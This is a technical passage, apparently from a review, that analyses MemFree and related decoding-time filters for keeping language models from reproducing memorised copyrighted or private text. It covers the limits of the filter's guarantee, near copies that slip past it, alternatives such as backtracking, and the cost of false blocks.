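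MemFree remains a standard point of comparison in work on copyright and privacy. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the current defences that act during generation. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, leaves it out and tests contrastive decoding instead. This method lowers the scores of tokens to which a second model, trained on the protected books, assigns high probability. It discourages copying without forbidding any particular sequence. On a Llama model, it reduced the benchmark's measure of literal copying by only about a quarter, even with a stronger penalty.

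### What the guarantee covers

MemFree never lets the model generate a token that would complete an n-gram on the list. If the list holds every n-gram of a protected text, the longest exact copy that can appear in an answer is n − 1 tokens. In their conference slides, Ippolito and colleagues promise no exact copy longer than n tokens, which is one token more than the true limit.

The guarantee holds only under these conditions:

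- The list includes the n-gram at every position in the protected text. A frequency threshold or an exempt source leaves gaps, as the four remaining passages in the experiment show.
- The data structure never misses an entry. A Bloom filter meets this condition as long as nobody deletes entries from it.
- The software checks every token that the decoding method could choose, which the printed code does only for greedy decoding.
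- At least one allowed token remains at each step. This is practically certain if the software blocks tokens before it shortens the list of candidates, but not if it does so afterwards.

Even then, the guarantee applies to sequences of tokens, not to the text a reader sees. A tokeniser normally splits a text in only one way, but a model can often spell the same word with different tokens. If the vocabulary contains "no" and "on" as well as "noon", the model in the example could write "pier at" followed by "no" and "on". The reader would see "pier at noon", but neither "pier at no" nor "at no on" is on the list.

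In one of Ippolito and colleagues' examples, the model came close to doing this. After the filter rejected "Activity" in a piece of program code, the model wrote the token "Activ" and continued with "ities". If it had continued with "ity", it would have written the forbidden word in full.

Checking the text itself closes this gap. "Noon", for example, is the same four bytes (the units in which computers store characters) however the model splits it into tokens. He and colleagues built a version of MemFree that checks bytes because some of the models they compared use different tokenisers. A token of English text averages about four bytes, so they multiplied n by four, turning a 10-gram into a sequence of 40 bytes.

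## The part already written and the passage that resumes

MemFree blocks the last token of a listed n-gram but leaves in place the n − 1 tokens the model has already written. Zhang and colleagues criticise the method because it disturbs the answer and still leaves a quotation of n − 1 tokens in it. With n = 10, that quotation is nine tokens, or about seven words. A single fragment of that length would rarely matter, but the model can resume the passage after the changed token and copy another nine tokens.

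### One change in every n tokens

The ferry sentence shows the pattern with n = 3. Suppose the list contains all of the sentence's 3-grams, the model has memorised the sentence, and the prompt contains none of it.

| Token the model prefers | 3-gram it would complete | On the list? | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | None yet | No | The |
| ferry | None yet | No | ferry |
| leaves | The ferry leaves | Yes | departs |
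| the | ferry departs the | No | the |
| north | departs the north | No | north |
| pier | the north pier | Yes | dock |
| at | north dock at | No | at |
| noon | dock at noon | No | noon |
| . | at noon . | Yes | ! |

The answer is "The ferry departs the north dock at noon!" It contains no listed 3-gram, but six of its nine tokens are copies, and a passenger could still learn from it when and where the ferry leaves.

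The same thing happens with any n. A substituted token belongs to up to n overlapping n-grams and normally breaks all of them. The next n-gram that can match starts just after the substitute, and the block cannot act until that n-gram's last token. The model can therefore copy n − 1 tokens between one change and the next. If it returns to the passage every time, the share of the answer that it copies is:

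(n − 1) / n

For an answer of 200 tokens, this gives:

| n | Tokens changed | Tokens copied | Share copied | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 180 | 90% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 40 | 160 | 80% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 66 | 134 | 67% | 0 |

The BLEU scores, calculated on the assumption that no token occurs twice, fall much faster than the share of tokens copied. At n = 3 the score is zero because no run of four tokens survives, although two thirds of the tokens are still in their original places. A block with a small n can therefore look much more effective on BLEU than it would to a reader.

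An example from Ippolito and colleagues follows this cycle. The prompt came from a table of health claims that food labels may carry, and the model continued with an entry on niacin in the same official wording. The filter rejected "claim", so the model wrote "claims". The model then wrote nine more words of the official wording, "may be used only for food which is at", before the filter rejected "least" and the model wrote "lest". Nine is n − 1 if each of these words is one token.

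A few words later, the filter rejected "in" after "as referred to". The model wrote a second "to", then continued with "in the claim". The extra word broke the match without removing anything. When a model inserts tokens instead of replacing them, the output can still contain the whole passage, with one extra token in every ten.

The model does not always return to the memorised passage after a substitution. A substitute can take the sentence somewhere else. After "The ferry leaves the north pier at dawn", for example, the model might go on to describe the sunrise. The model is more likely to return when the substitute is close to the original, such as a plural or a misspelling, and when it has memorised the passage so firmly that one wrong token hardly affects its next prediction. Some of the published outputs continue in the model's own words. One of these, prompted with a fantasy novel,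 turns into a repetitive exchange about whether the narrator is a girl.

If the model returns to a long passage with probability q after each change, it copies an average of (n − 1) / (1 − q) tokens before leaving the passage for good. With n = 10, that is 90 tokens if it returns nine times in ten and 18 if it returns half the time. Ippolito and colleagues give examples of the model returning and of it not returning, but they don't give a value for q.

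### Whether the prompt counts

MemFree also checks n-grams that begin in the prompt, so the first nine tokens that the model generates are not always exempt from the filter. If the prompt is an excerpt from the passage, as in the extraction test that Cooper and colleagues use, the filter can reject the first generated token.

| Case, with n = 10 | Positions changed in a 50-token copy |
|---|---|
| The prompt counts and ends with the passage | 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 |
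| The prompt does not count, or contains other text | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |

Both cases need five changes and leave 45 copied tokens. The difference matters most for short answers, because in the second case blocking does not change a copy of up to nine tokens.

Ippolito and colleagues report that matches peaked at the first and tenth tokens after the prompt. Their code should produce the first peak, but the second seems to come one token early, because any 10-gram that ends at the tenth token includes the first, which the filter has already changed. The chart most likely counts positions from 0, as Python does, which would make its position 10 the eleventh token. A true peak at the tenth token would have to come from other answers, in which the first token passed the filter and the model immediately began copying a different listed text.

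In ordinary use, the prompt often does not help the filter recognise the start of a memorised passage. Someone who asks for the opening of a novel by its title has typed none of the novel's text. Chat systems also place special markers between the user's message and the answer. An n-gram that spans the two contains these markers and cannot match the list, so even a pasted excerpt does not help unless the software removes the markers before checking.

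The free tokens then come where copying is most common. He and colleagues gave 180 excerpts from copyrighted books to Llama 3.1 70B and recorded where the first copied run began in each continuation. These starting points clustered at the beginning of the continuations and were much less common further in, even when the researchers counted only the longer overlaps.

### Secrets shorter than the n-gram

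A phone number or an email address may take fewer than n tokens. The filter cannot recognise it alone, only as part of a longer run copied from the same source. If a secret has m tokens and the model copies r tokens of the source directly before it, the secret passes whole as long as:

r + m ≤ n − 1

Suppose a protected notice reads "For lost property, call the harbour office on 555-0142" and the number takes four tokens. With n = 10, the model can copy the number and up to five tokens before it without triggering the block. If the model writes "The office's number is 555-0142", the number appears in full because the wording before it is new.

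Copying more of the notice does not reliably protect the number either. If the run starts six tokens before the number, with the comma, the block falls on the number's last token. If that token is "42", the reader has "555-01" and only two digits left to guess. If the run starts earlier, the block may fall just before the number. The filter then cannot block any of the next nine tokens, so the model can output the whole number.

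Ippolito and colleagues show this with an email address in a web page's code. The filter blocked the colon in "mailto:", so the model wrote "://" instead, which broke the link, but it still went on to write a complete email address.

A list of 10-grams therefore does not guarantee that secrets shorter than ten tokens will be blocked. To protect them, an operator needs a separate list that stores each secret at its full length.

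### How much survives in tests

In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues compared the answers of four GPT-Neo models with the true continuations and confirmed that recognisable text gets past the filter. The average similarity rose with model size when there was no filter, but with MemFree the average BLEU score stayed near 0.6 at every size.

An average of 0.6 is high for text that is supposed to differ from the original. A 50-token copy with every tenth token replaced scores about 0.76, while unrelated text scores close to zero. But the average could come from a mixture of near-perfect copies and unrelated answers. The prompts were also mostly text that occurs many times in the training data, so 0.6 does not describe ordinary use.

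A model that returns to the original text after every block thus scores barely above 0.75, the threshold for counting a passage as memorised. Changing a sixth token in the middle of a copied run would lower the score to about 0.71, although 44 of the 50 tokens would still be copies.

In a sample of 6,000 answers from the largest model, most needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens. We can't tell from this count how much the model copied. Even with five changes, it could have copied the other 45 tokens. An answer may also need few changes because the model left the passage, because it was never copying, or because the list lacked some of the passage's n-grams.

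The clearest failures are the answers that still scored above 0.9. Many, though not all, are lists of numbers or other repetitive text. In one, which scored 0.95, the model counted upwards from 293 and altered a few digits. Another reproduced a notice about event reservations word for word. Repetitive text is easy to resume because each item largely determines the next, even when an earlier one has been altered. These failures are less worrying than a copied novel, and they make the average worse than it would be for prose alone.

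Blocking occasionally made an answer more similar to the original. Almost all of these increases were trivial, but in 0.16% of the samples the similarity score rose by more than 0.1. A likely reason is that the model was about to switch from the true passage to another listed text, and when the filter blocked the switch, the model's next choice led back to the passage.

Ippolito and colleagues also tested Pythia, another family of open models trained on the Pile. These models produced more near copies than GPT-Neo, and MemFree was slightly less effective at reducing them. MemFree also reduced near copies in a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

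Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a newer model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on news articles, used MemFree with n = 6, and measured the Levenshtein distance between each answer and the article's true continuation. MemFree raised the average distance only slightly. Their method, BloomScrub, which rewrites finished answers, raised it much more.

One example from Zhang and colleagues comes from a storm report: "Bill is forecast to approach Bermuda late Friday night or Saturday." They say the block removed the "ed" from "forecasted" and left an extra space, but most of the text stayed the same. "Forecast" is standard English, so a reader would notice at most the space, although Zhang and colleagues present the change partly as damage to the writing.

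The average distance is weaker evidence than the example. Only about a fifth of the unprotected answers contained a copied run of more than 100 characters. The rest already differed from the articles, which limits how much even a perfect filter could raise the average. BloomScrub's increase is also larger partly because it rewords whole answers.

### Using a smaller n

The simplest fix is to shorten the n-grams, but the share of the passage the model can copy falls slowly as n decreases. Even n = 2, which forbids every listed pair of neighbouring tokens, would let the model copy half of the passage if it always returned to it after a blocked token.

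A smaller n helps more when the model sometimes leaves the memorised passage after a forced change, because changes come more often and each gives it another chance to leave. If the model returns to the passage after nine in ten changes, it copies an average of 90 tokens with n = 10, 40 with n = 5 and 20 with n = 3.

These gains come with worse writing. He and colleagues saw MemFree close three quarters of the copying gap in only one model pair. At that level of protection, its best result had 37% of factual claims supported by sources and a fluency score of 3.18 out of 5, compared with 53% and 4.02 for Anchored Decoding. Zhang and colleagues chose n = 6 because smaller values reduced copying further but made the answers worse.

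### Going back to the start of the match

Software could instead delete the retained prefix by backtracking. When a token is about to complete a listed n-gram, the software would return to the first token of the match, forbid that token, and let the model continue from there.

In the worst case, the model returns to the passage after every replacement. With n = 10, the model completes a listed 10-gram, and the software deletes the run and replaces its first token. The model then resumes the passage at the next token, and the same thing happens one position later. By the end, the software has replaced every token of the passage except the last nine, and the model has run about ten steps for each token kept. The model would probably leave the passage much sooner, because so little of it would remain in the answer to continue from.

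The filter still misses runs shorter than n tokens, so short secrets can pass. If the match begins in the prompt, the software can go back only as far as the first token of the answer.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) uses backtracking to remove clichés such as "voice barely above a whisper". When a whole banned phrase has appeared, the software returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. With lists of up to 8,000 patterns, it removed every banned phrase from the output of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and an AI judge rated the writing slightly better than before. Banning the first token of each phrase everywhere instead lowered the rating to 28 out of 100 with the longest list.

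Frequent backtracking cut the model's generation speed by 69% to 96%, making it about three to 25 times slower. A list of memorised passages would be far longer than 8,000 entries, but the slowdown depends on how often the model generates text that matches an entry, which might be rare in ordinary answers.

The sampler also lets a phrase through if the model draws the same first token again after its probability has been reduced, which would be risky for protected text. The sampler multiplies that probability by 10^(−10s), where the operator sets the strength s between 0 and 1. At s = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.999 would still have about 0.99 after rescaling, so the model would nearly always repeat a firmly memorised passage. A filter for such passages would need a strength close to 1 or an outright ban.

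Backtracking has worked well on short secrets from training data. Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues (2024), in *IterGen*, tried to extract email addresses from nine models using the Enron collection, a large set of company emails often included in training data. When their software detects a leaked address during generation, it goes back to the point before the address and has the model try again. It also lowers the probability of tokens already tried, so that the model does not keep producing the same address.

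Each model leaked between 45 and 67 addresses without protection and none with backtracking. The models generated about four to seven extra tokens per prompt and took 25% to 58% longer, and the text became only slightly less predictable. The software looks for the address itself, so changing the wording before it does not get around the block. The method adds little work here because an address is short and the software rarely has much to delete.

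Some general evidence also suggests that backtracking works better than carrying on. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes a small model trained on artificial data, with a second program that signals when the model should backtrack. The model was much less accurate when it had to complete the flagged text without backtracking. But that experiment measured correctness, and a memorised passage is a harder case because the model's most likely continuation is the one the software must avoid. There seems to be no published test of backtracking on long memorised passages.

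### Looking ahead and holding text back

Lookahead means trying out a continuation before accepting the next token. *Adaptive Backtracking for Privacy Protection in Large Language Models* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes ABack, a system that combines lookahead with backtracking. ABack protects personal details in documents that a company's software retrieves and gives to the model along with a question.

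ABack first has a model list the private details in those documents, such as a person's occupation. If the next token could begin one of them, as "AI" could begin "AI developer", the system generates five more tokens to check whether the detail appears. If it doesn't, the system keeps the new text. Otherwise, a language model judges where the answer began to lead to the disclosure, and the system rewrites the answer from there. In one example, it goes back to "I'll summarize her situation" and produces a vaguer statement that she works in technology.

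ABack scored up to 15% higher than the strongest alternatives on a measure that combines privacy with answer quality. The test covered short details from documents in the model's context, so it provides little evidence about long passages stored in the weights.

To look ahead, MemFree would have to generate up to nine tokens beyond each candidate that might begin a listed 10-gram, which is about as much work as writing the tokens and going back. Blocking a match after its first few tokens would avoid that work, but it would have the same effect as using a smaller n, including the harm to ordinary phrases.

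Both repairs work only if the reader has not yet seen the text. Many products display an answer as the model generates it, and the software cannot take back a protected line that is already on the screen, so it would have to hold back at least the latest n − 1 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, holding back nine tokens adds about 0.2 seconds before the first word appears. The wait grows whenever the software backtracks. In the worst case above, the same model would deliver only about five tokens per second.

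Some code completion tools already check text before displaying it. Ippolito and colleagues describe an optional filter in GitHub's Copilot in 2022 that compared each suggestion and the surrounding code with public code, and hid the suggestion if about 150 characters matched. This leaves no retained prefix on the screen, but the user loses the suggestion. Ippolito, He, Zhang and their respective colleagues all ran MemFree without holding text back, so their results do not show how much a buffer combined with backtracking would improve it.

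## Copies that contain no listed n-gram

A copy never triggers the filter if it differs from the original at least once in every n consecutive tokens, because it then contains no listed n-gram. A few scattered changes are rarely enough, but a change of format, such as writing everything in capitals, alters nearly every token. Backtracking and holding text back do not help with these copies, because both depend on the filter finding a match.

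### Why a small difference hides a copy

The model receives each token as a number, its place in the vocabulary. "Noon", "noon" and "NOON" have different numbers, and the tokeniser may split the last into two tokens. Many vocabularies also store a word together with the space before it, so "pier" has one number in the middle of a line and another at the start.

A Bloom filter cannot detect near matches, because its hash functions map n-grams that differ by one letter to unrelated positions. Liu and colleagues note that randomly flipping the case of letters easily produces a text that has entirely different tokens but is still readable to a person.

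Renaming the variables in copied program code breaks the matching text into short pieces. Short functions use their variables in almost every line, so few runs of ten tokens stay unchanged. Translating the names into another language has the same effect, and the program still does what it did before.

### The tests of 2022

Ippolito and colleagues tried this on GitHub's Copilot with its filter for public code switched on, using a well-known function from the video game Quake that quickly computes an inverse square root. Copilot stopped before completing the function in its usual form. But it wrote out the whole function as comments (notes that the computer ignores) and produced another version with French variable names, which showed that the model could restyle the code while recalling it.

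Those copies came from prompts designed to change the style, but Copilot also let near copies through when the researchers simply gave it text that occurs many times in the Pile. In a standard licence notice, it misspelled "redistribute" and changed the capitalisation of two short words. In another file only the spacing differed, although according to GitHub's documentation the filter ignored spacing. Ippolito and colleagues suspect that the model had replaced tabs with spaces. They report several near copies from ordinary prompts, but not how often the filter missed them.

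They then tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM, all general-purpose models without a filter. The models' training data were secret, so the researchers chose documents that the models had probably memorised. Each model received the first 100 words of a document in one of four formats. A document counted as memorised if the model's next 50 words scored at least 0.75 on BLEU against the true continuation. The table shows how many documents each version of GPT-3 reproduced.

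| Documents | Version | Original format | Double spaces | Lower case | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 open-source licences | Original | 23 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 42 open-source licences | v2 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| 100 famous speeches | Original | 20 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 100 famous speeches | v2 | 12 | 6 | 11 | 3 |

The answers kept the format of the prompt, so a licence that began in capitals continued in capitals. Changing the format made recall harder, but much less so for v2 than for the other version, which was reportedly the same size. The models recalled the openings of novels less often, with v2 continuing seven of 77 in the original format and five in lower case. The larger PaLM model reproduced far more text than the smaller one, and prompts in capitals were again the least likely to produce a copy.

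Some of the four formats hide a copy from a list of 10-grams better than others. Capitals and double spaces change almost every token. In ordinary prose, lower case changes only names and the first words of sentences, so a long sentence often has ten unchanged tokens in a row. Many of the lower-case copies would therefore still have triggered a block.

These models are several generations old, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a current model would do the same. Blocking has this weakness with any model, because a list of exact token sequences cannot match a sequence that is not on it.

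### What normalisation repairs

Normalisation removes some of these differences before the comparison. The table shows its effect on altered versions of the ferry sentence when the software ignores capitalisation, punctuation and extra spaces, and compares characters instead of tokens.

| Change | Altered text | Does it match after normalisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | THE FERRY LEAVES THE NORTH PIER AT NOON. | Yes |
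| Spacing | The original words with two spaces between them | Yes |
| Tokens | "Noon" written as "no" and "on" | Yes |
| Spelling | Teh fery leeves the nroth peir at noone. | No |
| Wording | At noon the ferry departs from the northern pier. | No |
| Language | Le ferry part de la jetée nord à midi. | No |

Normalisation would also have caught the Quake function written as comments, because removing punctuation removes the comment marks, but it would have missed the version with French names. Software for finding copied code can handle renaming by replacing every variable name with the same placeholder. However, this also makes many loops that were not copied look identical.

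A spelling checker could repair some misspellings in the same way, but it might also change names and technical terms and so create false matches. To catch reworded copies, the software would need to detect when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, which no fixed rule for cleaning up text can do.

Comparing characters also requires more lookups at each decoding step. A five-letter token completes five new 25-character sequences, and the software must look up all of them because a listed sequence may end in the middle of the token. MemFree needs little computation because it does only one lookup per candidate, which is enough only when the list and the model use the same tokens.

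### How common near copies are

The 2022 estimate that near copies can double the number of memorised passages depends on the BLEU threshold of 0.75, which Ippolito and colleagues chose by looking at examples. Every example they inspected above the threshold was clearly memorised, and so were some below it. They warn that the threshold may include passages that aren't memorised and miss others that are, because human judges didn't check it.

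The more recent study by Cooper and colleagues uses a looser test, which allows up to five token edits in a fifty-token continuation. For *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages that only this test could find rose from 76 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 1,606 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model produced a near copy of these passages in about one attempt in 12 on average, and in 86% of attempts for the most extreme passage.

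Exact copies can be a small part of the risk. For a typical extractable passage of the novel, the exact text accounted for only about 28% of the smallest Llama 2 model's chance of producing a recognisable copy. For nearly half of the Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 7B, the model had no chance of producing the exact text. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on several editions of the novel, or may have learned common variations in spelling and punctuation, but they have not tested either explanation.

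However, these numbers overstate how many copies would get past MemFree. Four edits split a fifty-token copy into at most five unchanged runs, which together contain at least 46 tokens, so at least one run must have ten tokens or more. A complete list of 10-grams would catch that run. A copy needs five edits to escape, and they must be well spread out. Most of the near copies in the study would therefore pass a check for whole passages but trigger a block on 10-grams, after which the model might resume the passage with one token changed. Fewer copies would avoid the list completely, and neither study counts them.

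In a later study, from July 2026, Cooper and colleagues also considered how many attempts it takes to produce a copy. They calculated how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce, with at least 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts per passage. The result was 12.3% of the book for exact copies and 18.7% when near copies were included. Including near copies therefore raised the total for this book by about half, rather than doubling it.

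In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri measured near misses token by token. They took 1,000 training passages from each of seven parts of the Pile and counted how many of each passage's last ten tokens the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked as the most likely next token.

| Tokens ranked first | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| All ten | 10.5% |
| Nine | 8.2% |
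| Eight | 10.6% |

Passages with one or two wrong tokens were thus nearly twice as common as passages with none. Code was the most exposed, with all ten tokens correct in more than 40% of the GitHub passages.

Chen and Shokri go too far in describing every passage with at least one miss, 89.5% of the total, as partially memorised. Any competent model guesses many tokens of ordinary prose correctly, and the Wikipedia test described earlier showed that ten tokens are too few to tell recall from prediction. Interpreting the Pythia figures as memorisation requires a baseline from unseen text.

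The test also gave the model the correct text again after every miss. A model writing on its own has to continue from its mistake and may never return to the passage. One miss in ten therefore shows that the model could write a near copy, but not that it would.

### Exact copies of text that was not in the data

A model can generate a passage word for word even when an n-gram test finds no match for it in the training data. In the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues gave the first model the opening 25 tokens of every training document and, where it generated the next 25 exactly, collected the 50-token sequence. Before retraining, they moved a 50-token window through the data and deleted every window that shared an n-gram with a collected sequence. The retrained model still completed 40% of the sequences with n = 50, which deletes only exact matches of the whole sequence,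 and 1% with n = 5.

The texts that the new model could still complete varied with the filter. After the 20-gram filter, they included a clause of the United States Constitution. After the 10-gram filter, they included a timetable in which Thursday's lesson follows the pattern of Wednesday's, and after the 5-gram filter they were mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues took a small random sample of these texts, searched the data for similar text, and found near-duplicates every time. They found no case in which a model had composed a long, distinctive passage by itself.

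A blocklist built from training data may therefore let an exact copy through. If the data contain only altered versions of a passage, the list holds the n-grams of those versions, but the model may still combine the versions into the original. Building the list from the protected work itself avoids this problem.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They took texts too recent to be in the models' original training data, including a news article and a company blog post, and trained the models on altered versions that shared no n-gram with the original. In many settings the models then reproduced the original almost perfectly. Even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced a text when about half the tokens in every altered version were random. Versions made of short separate pieces worked much less well. The result matters most when someone wants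 to hide a text from a check of the training data, because a search for shared n-grams would find nothing.

Cooper and colleagues object to the broader conclusion some readers draw that a completed passage is weak evidence of memorisation. They count a near-duplicate in the data as the passage itself, because the model has seen its content. Liu and colleagues describe many of the surviving passages as effectively members of the training data, so the two sides differ mainly over what "in the training data" should mean. Under either view, a filter that checks for shared n-grams is a poor test of whether two texts are the same.

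### Plot and characters

A story can also borrow from a novel without copying its sentences. American copyright law covers some such borrowing. A court explained in 1930 that protection could not stop at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Facts and general ideas are free to use, and courts decide case by case where an idea ends and an author's expression of it begins.

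Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured both literal and non-literal copying in *CopyBench*. For literal copying, they gave models 200 words from a novel and compared the models' next 50 words with the novel's. For non-literal copying, they asked models for an original story that began with an event from a known novel, then counted the stories that shared more than five events or more than three further characters with the book. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B.

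| Type of copying | Without MemFree | With MemFree |
|---|---|---|
| Literal text | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| Events | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Characters | 15.6% | 15.5% |

MemFree nearly eliminated literal copying as measured here but did not change the copying of character names or events. This is expected, because a character's name is usually shorter than an n-gram and an event has no fixed wording. The event counts are rough, because when people checked a sample, about a third of the events that the software had marked as present were absent. That uncertainty affects both columns alike, so it gives no reason to think that MemFree had a hidden effect.

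### How loose a match can be

To catch more altered copies, an operator has to use a looser match, which also catches text that nobody copied. The deletions in Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment show how abruptly these false matches can increase.

| Length of shared run that counts as a match | Share of training data deleted |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.05% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% |
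| 5 tokens | 31% |

The collected sequences contained at most about eight million different 5-grams, but deleting the text around each match removed nearly a third of 33.6 billion tokens. The matching 5-grams themselves made up a much smaller share, because each match removed at least 50 tokens. Even so, most of the deleted text was probably unrelated to the sequences that the researchers wanted to remove.

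The software could also keep the n-grams long and allow a few differences when matching them. Checking every variant is impractical, because Cooper and colleagues calculate that a fifty-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens, even with a small vocabulary of 32,000. Instead, an operator could store each 10-gram ten times, with a different token left blank each time, and blank the same positions at lookup. The list would then match any stored 10-gram with one token replaced, but would take about ten times the memory.

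A copy gets past such a list only if it differs from the original in at least two of every ten tokens. The model could still keep 80% of the passage, the same share as with ordinary 5-grams, but the software would block an innocent phrase only if it matched in nine places instead of five. Inserted or deleted tokens would still cause misses because they shift every token after them.

Every method needs a threshold for how much similarity is too much, and researchers have not agreed on one. The table applies three of their rules to an invented copy, a fifty-token passage in which every eighth token differs from the original. For simplicity, each token is one word and no word occurs twice.

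| Source of the rule | What counts as a copy | Result for the invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ippolito and colleagues | BLEU above 0.75 | 0.68, not a copy |
| Cooper and colleagues | At most five token edits in 50 | Six edits, not a copy |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.8 | 0.88, a copy |

A reader would have little doubt that a passage was copied if 44 of its 50 words matched the original. But the right threshold for counting a passage as a copy also depends on the material. Changing six words in a licence may leave its meaning intact, while changing six numbers in a table of figures may remove all the information worth protecting.

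One way to choose a matching rule, proposed by Cooper and colleagues, is to run it on text that the model cannot have memorised. The rule is strict enough if it rarely flags such text. Judging by the Wikipedia tests described earlier, a loose match would meet this standard for fifty-token passages but not for ten-token ones.

Short passages are especially hard to block during generation because the decision comes after about ten tokens, when a loose match is least reliable. Software that checks the finished answer can compare whole passages.

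## What blocking costs in ordinary use

A filter also changes answers that copy nothing worth protecting. Its list contains some phrases that anyone may use, and a Bloom filter also rejects some phrases that aren't on the list. When the filter blocks a phrase, the model has to continue with a less probable word, which can make the sentence clumsy or false.

### Names, titles and permitted quotations

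A list built from a protected text also includes phrases that nobody owns. Zhang and colleagues cite "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", a 62-character name that appears in their news articles. With n = 6, their setting for MemFree, the model can write at most five tokens of the name in a row. If each word is one token, it can get only as far as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus". Raising n to 10 would probably not help, because the full name probably takes more than ten tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this hard removal because the rule allows no exceptions.

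They also consider other long quotations low-risk, including a string of song titles and a standard phrase about "gender, sexual orientation, gender identity, or disability". Program code has stock phrases too, such as the common loop opening "for (int i = 0; i < n", which takes about ten tokens and almost certainly occurs often enough in the Pile to be on MemFree's list.

Whether someone may quote a passage often depends on the purpose. A reviewer may quote a line of a novel, a publisher may have licensed its articles, and a programmer may need the exact text of a software licence. A passage has the same tokens whether or not copying it is permitted, so the filter cannot distinguish permitted copying from prohibited copying.

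### Benchmark answers that the filter would block

Ippolito and colleagues estimated the possible damage by checking the reference answers of standard language tests against their filter of repeated 10-grams. The table shows seven of the tests.

| Test | Reference answers | Answers with at least one match | Share of all 10-grams that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BillSum | Summaries of US bills | 88.6% | 3.0% |
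| arXiv | Summaries of scientific papers | 86.8% | 1.4% |
| XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Short answers to questions | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| MLSum, German | News summaries | 58.7% | 2.6% |
| WebNLG, English | Sentences stating given facts | 27.4% | 4.7% |
| WebNLG, Russian | Sentences stating given facts | 99.6% | 42.9% |

The percentages in the first column depend heavily on text length, because a long summary has many chances to match, while nine in ten SQuAD answers are too short to contain a 10-gram. The few long answers in question-answering tests are often names, such as "Paris Saint-Germain F.C.", which helps explain why a larger share of their 10-grams match.

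The filter's false positives also inflate the figures. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 85% of 200-token texts would contain a match even if none of their 10-grams were on the list. Only 1.4% of the arXiv 10-grams match in total, so most of those matches are probably false. For BillSum, about two thirds of the matches should be real, because the titles of laws recur in many documents.

These percentages describe a worst case, the share of reference answers that a model could not reproduce exactly even if it had memorised them. A model normally words its summary differently from the reference, and changing one word seldom makes a summary wrong. But when a question's only correct answer is a long name, the block can make the answer wrong.

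Blocking disrupts text in other languages more because GPT-Neo splits it into more tokens. One 10-gram on the list is just "für verfassungswidrig." ("unconstitutional", preceded by its preposition), which a German court reporter can hardly avoid. The Russian figure is probably so high because ten tokens often cover only a word or two. A setting that blocks phrases of about seven words in English can therefore block ordinary vocabulary in another language. A tokeniser trained on more languages would reduce the difference.

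### False positives over a whole answer

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but the software looks up a new n-gram for every token the model wants to write. If p is the false-positive rate and the answer has T tokens, the chance of at least one wrong block is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

For an answer of 200 tokens, this gives:

| False-positive rate | Average number of wrong blocks | Chance of at least one | Bits per stored n-gram |
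|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 9.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 14.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2% | 19.2 |

Checking the text in smaller units makes wrong blocks more likely. The same answer is about 800 bytes long, so a filter that checks a sequence ending at every byte makes about 800 lookups. At a false-match rate of 0.1% per lookup, the chance of at least one wrong block rises from 18% to 55%.

A wrong block often does little harm. If the model was about to write "The ferry departs" and the filter rejects "departs", the model can write "leaves" instead. The harm is much greater when only one token is right, as with a digit in a date, part of a surname, the word "not" or a variable name in a program. If 20 of the 200 tokens are of this kind and the filter wrongly blocks tokens at a rate of 1%, the chance that it blocks at least one of the 20 is about 18%.

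The errors are also permanent. A Bloom filter gives the same result every time it looks up the same n-gram, so a phrase blocked by mistake stays blocked for every user. Rebuilding the filter with different hash functions would unblock that phrase but mistakenly block others.

### What a forced word does to a sentence

When the filter rejects a token, the model has already written the words before it. Suppose it has written "The crossing takes an" and the filter rejects "hour". The model now needs another word that can follow "an". It might write "average of fifty minutes", which is fluent but gives a different time. In the earlier worked example, the block changed a departure time from noon to dawn. A reader can spot a grammatical mistake but has no reason to doubt a well-formed sentence that gives the wrong time.

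The damage tends to be worst where the model was most certain. When the software removes tokens with a total probability of p, it multiplies the probability of every other token by:

1 / (1 − p)

If p is 0.5, the remaining tokens become twice as likely. If p is 0.999, they become a thousand times as likely, so a misspelling that the model would have produced once in 5,000 attempts now appears once in five. Blocking a firmly memorised phrase often leaves only poor alternatives like this, which helps explain the "lest" for "least" in the food-label example and the stray space in the Bermuda forecast.

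A block can also fall in the middle of a word. The list contains "längst überfäll", the German for "long overdue" without its last two letters. If the tokeniser splits the second word into several pieces, the model may write the first piece before the filter rejects the next. The model then has to finish the word another way, and the result may not be a real word.

Odd wording can also reveal what is on the list, because a user who notices that an obvious word is missing can guess that the filter blocked it.

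### Why tests disagree about the cost

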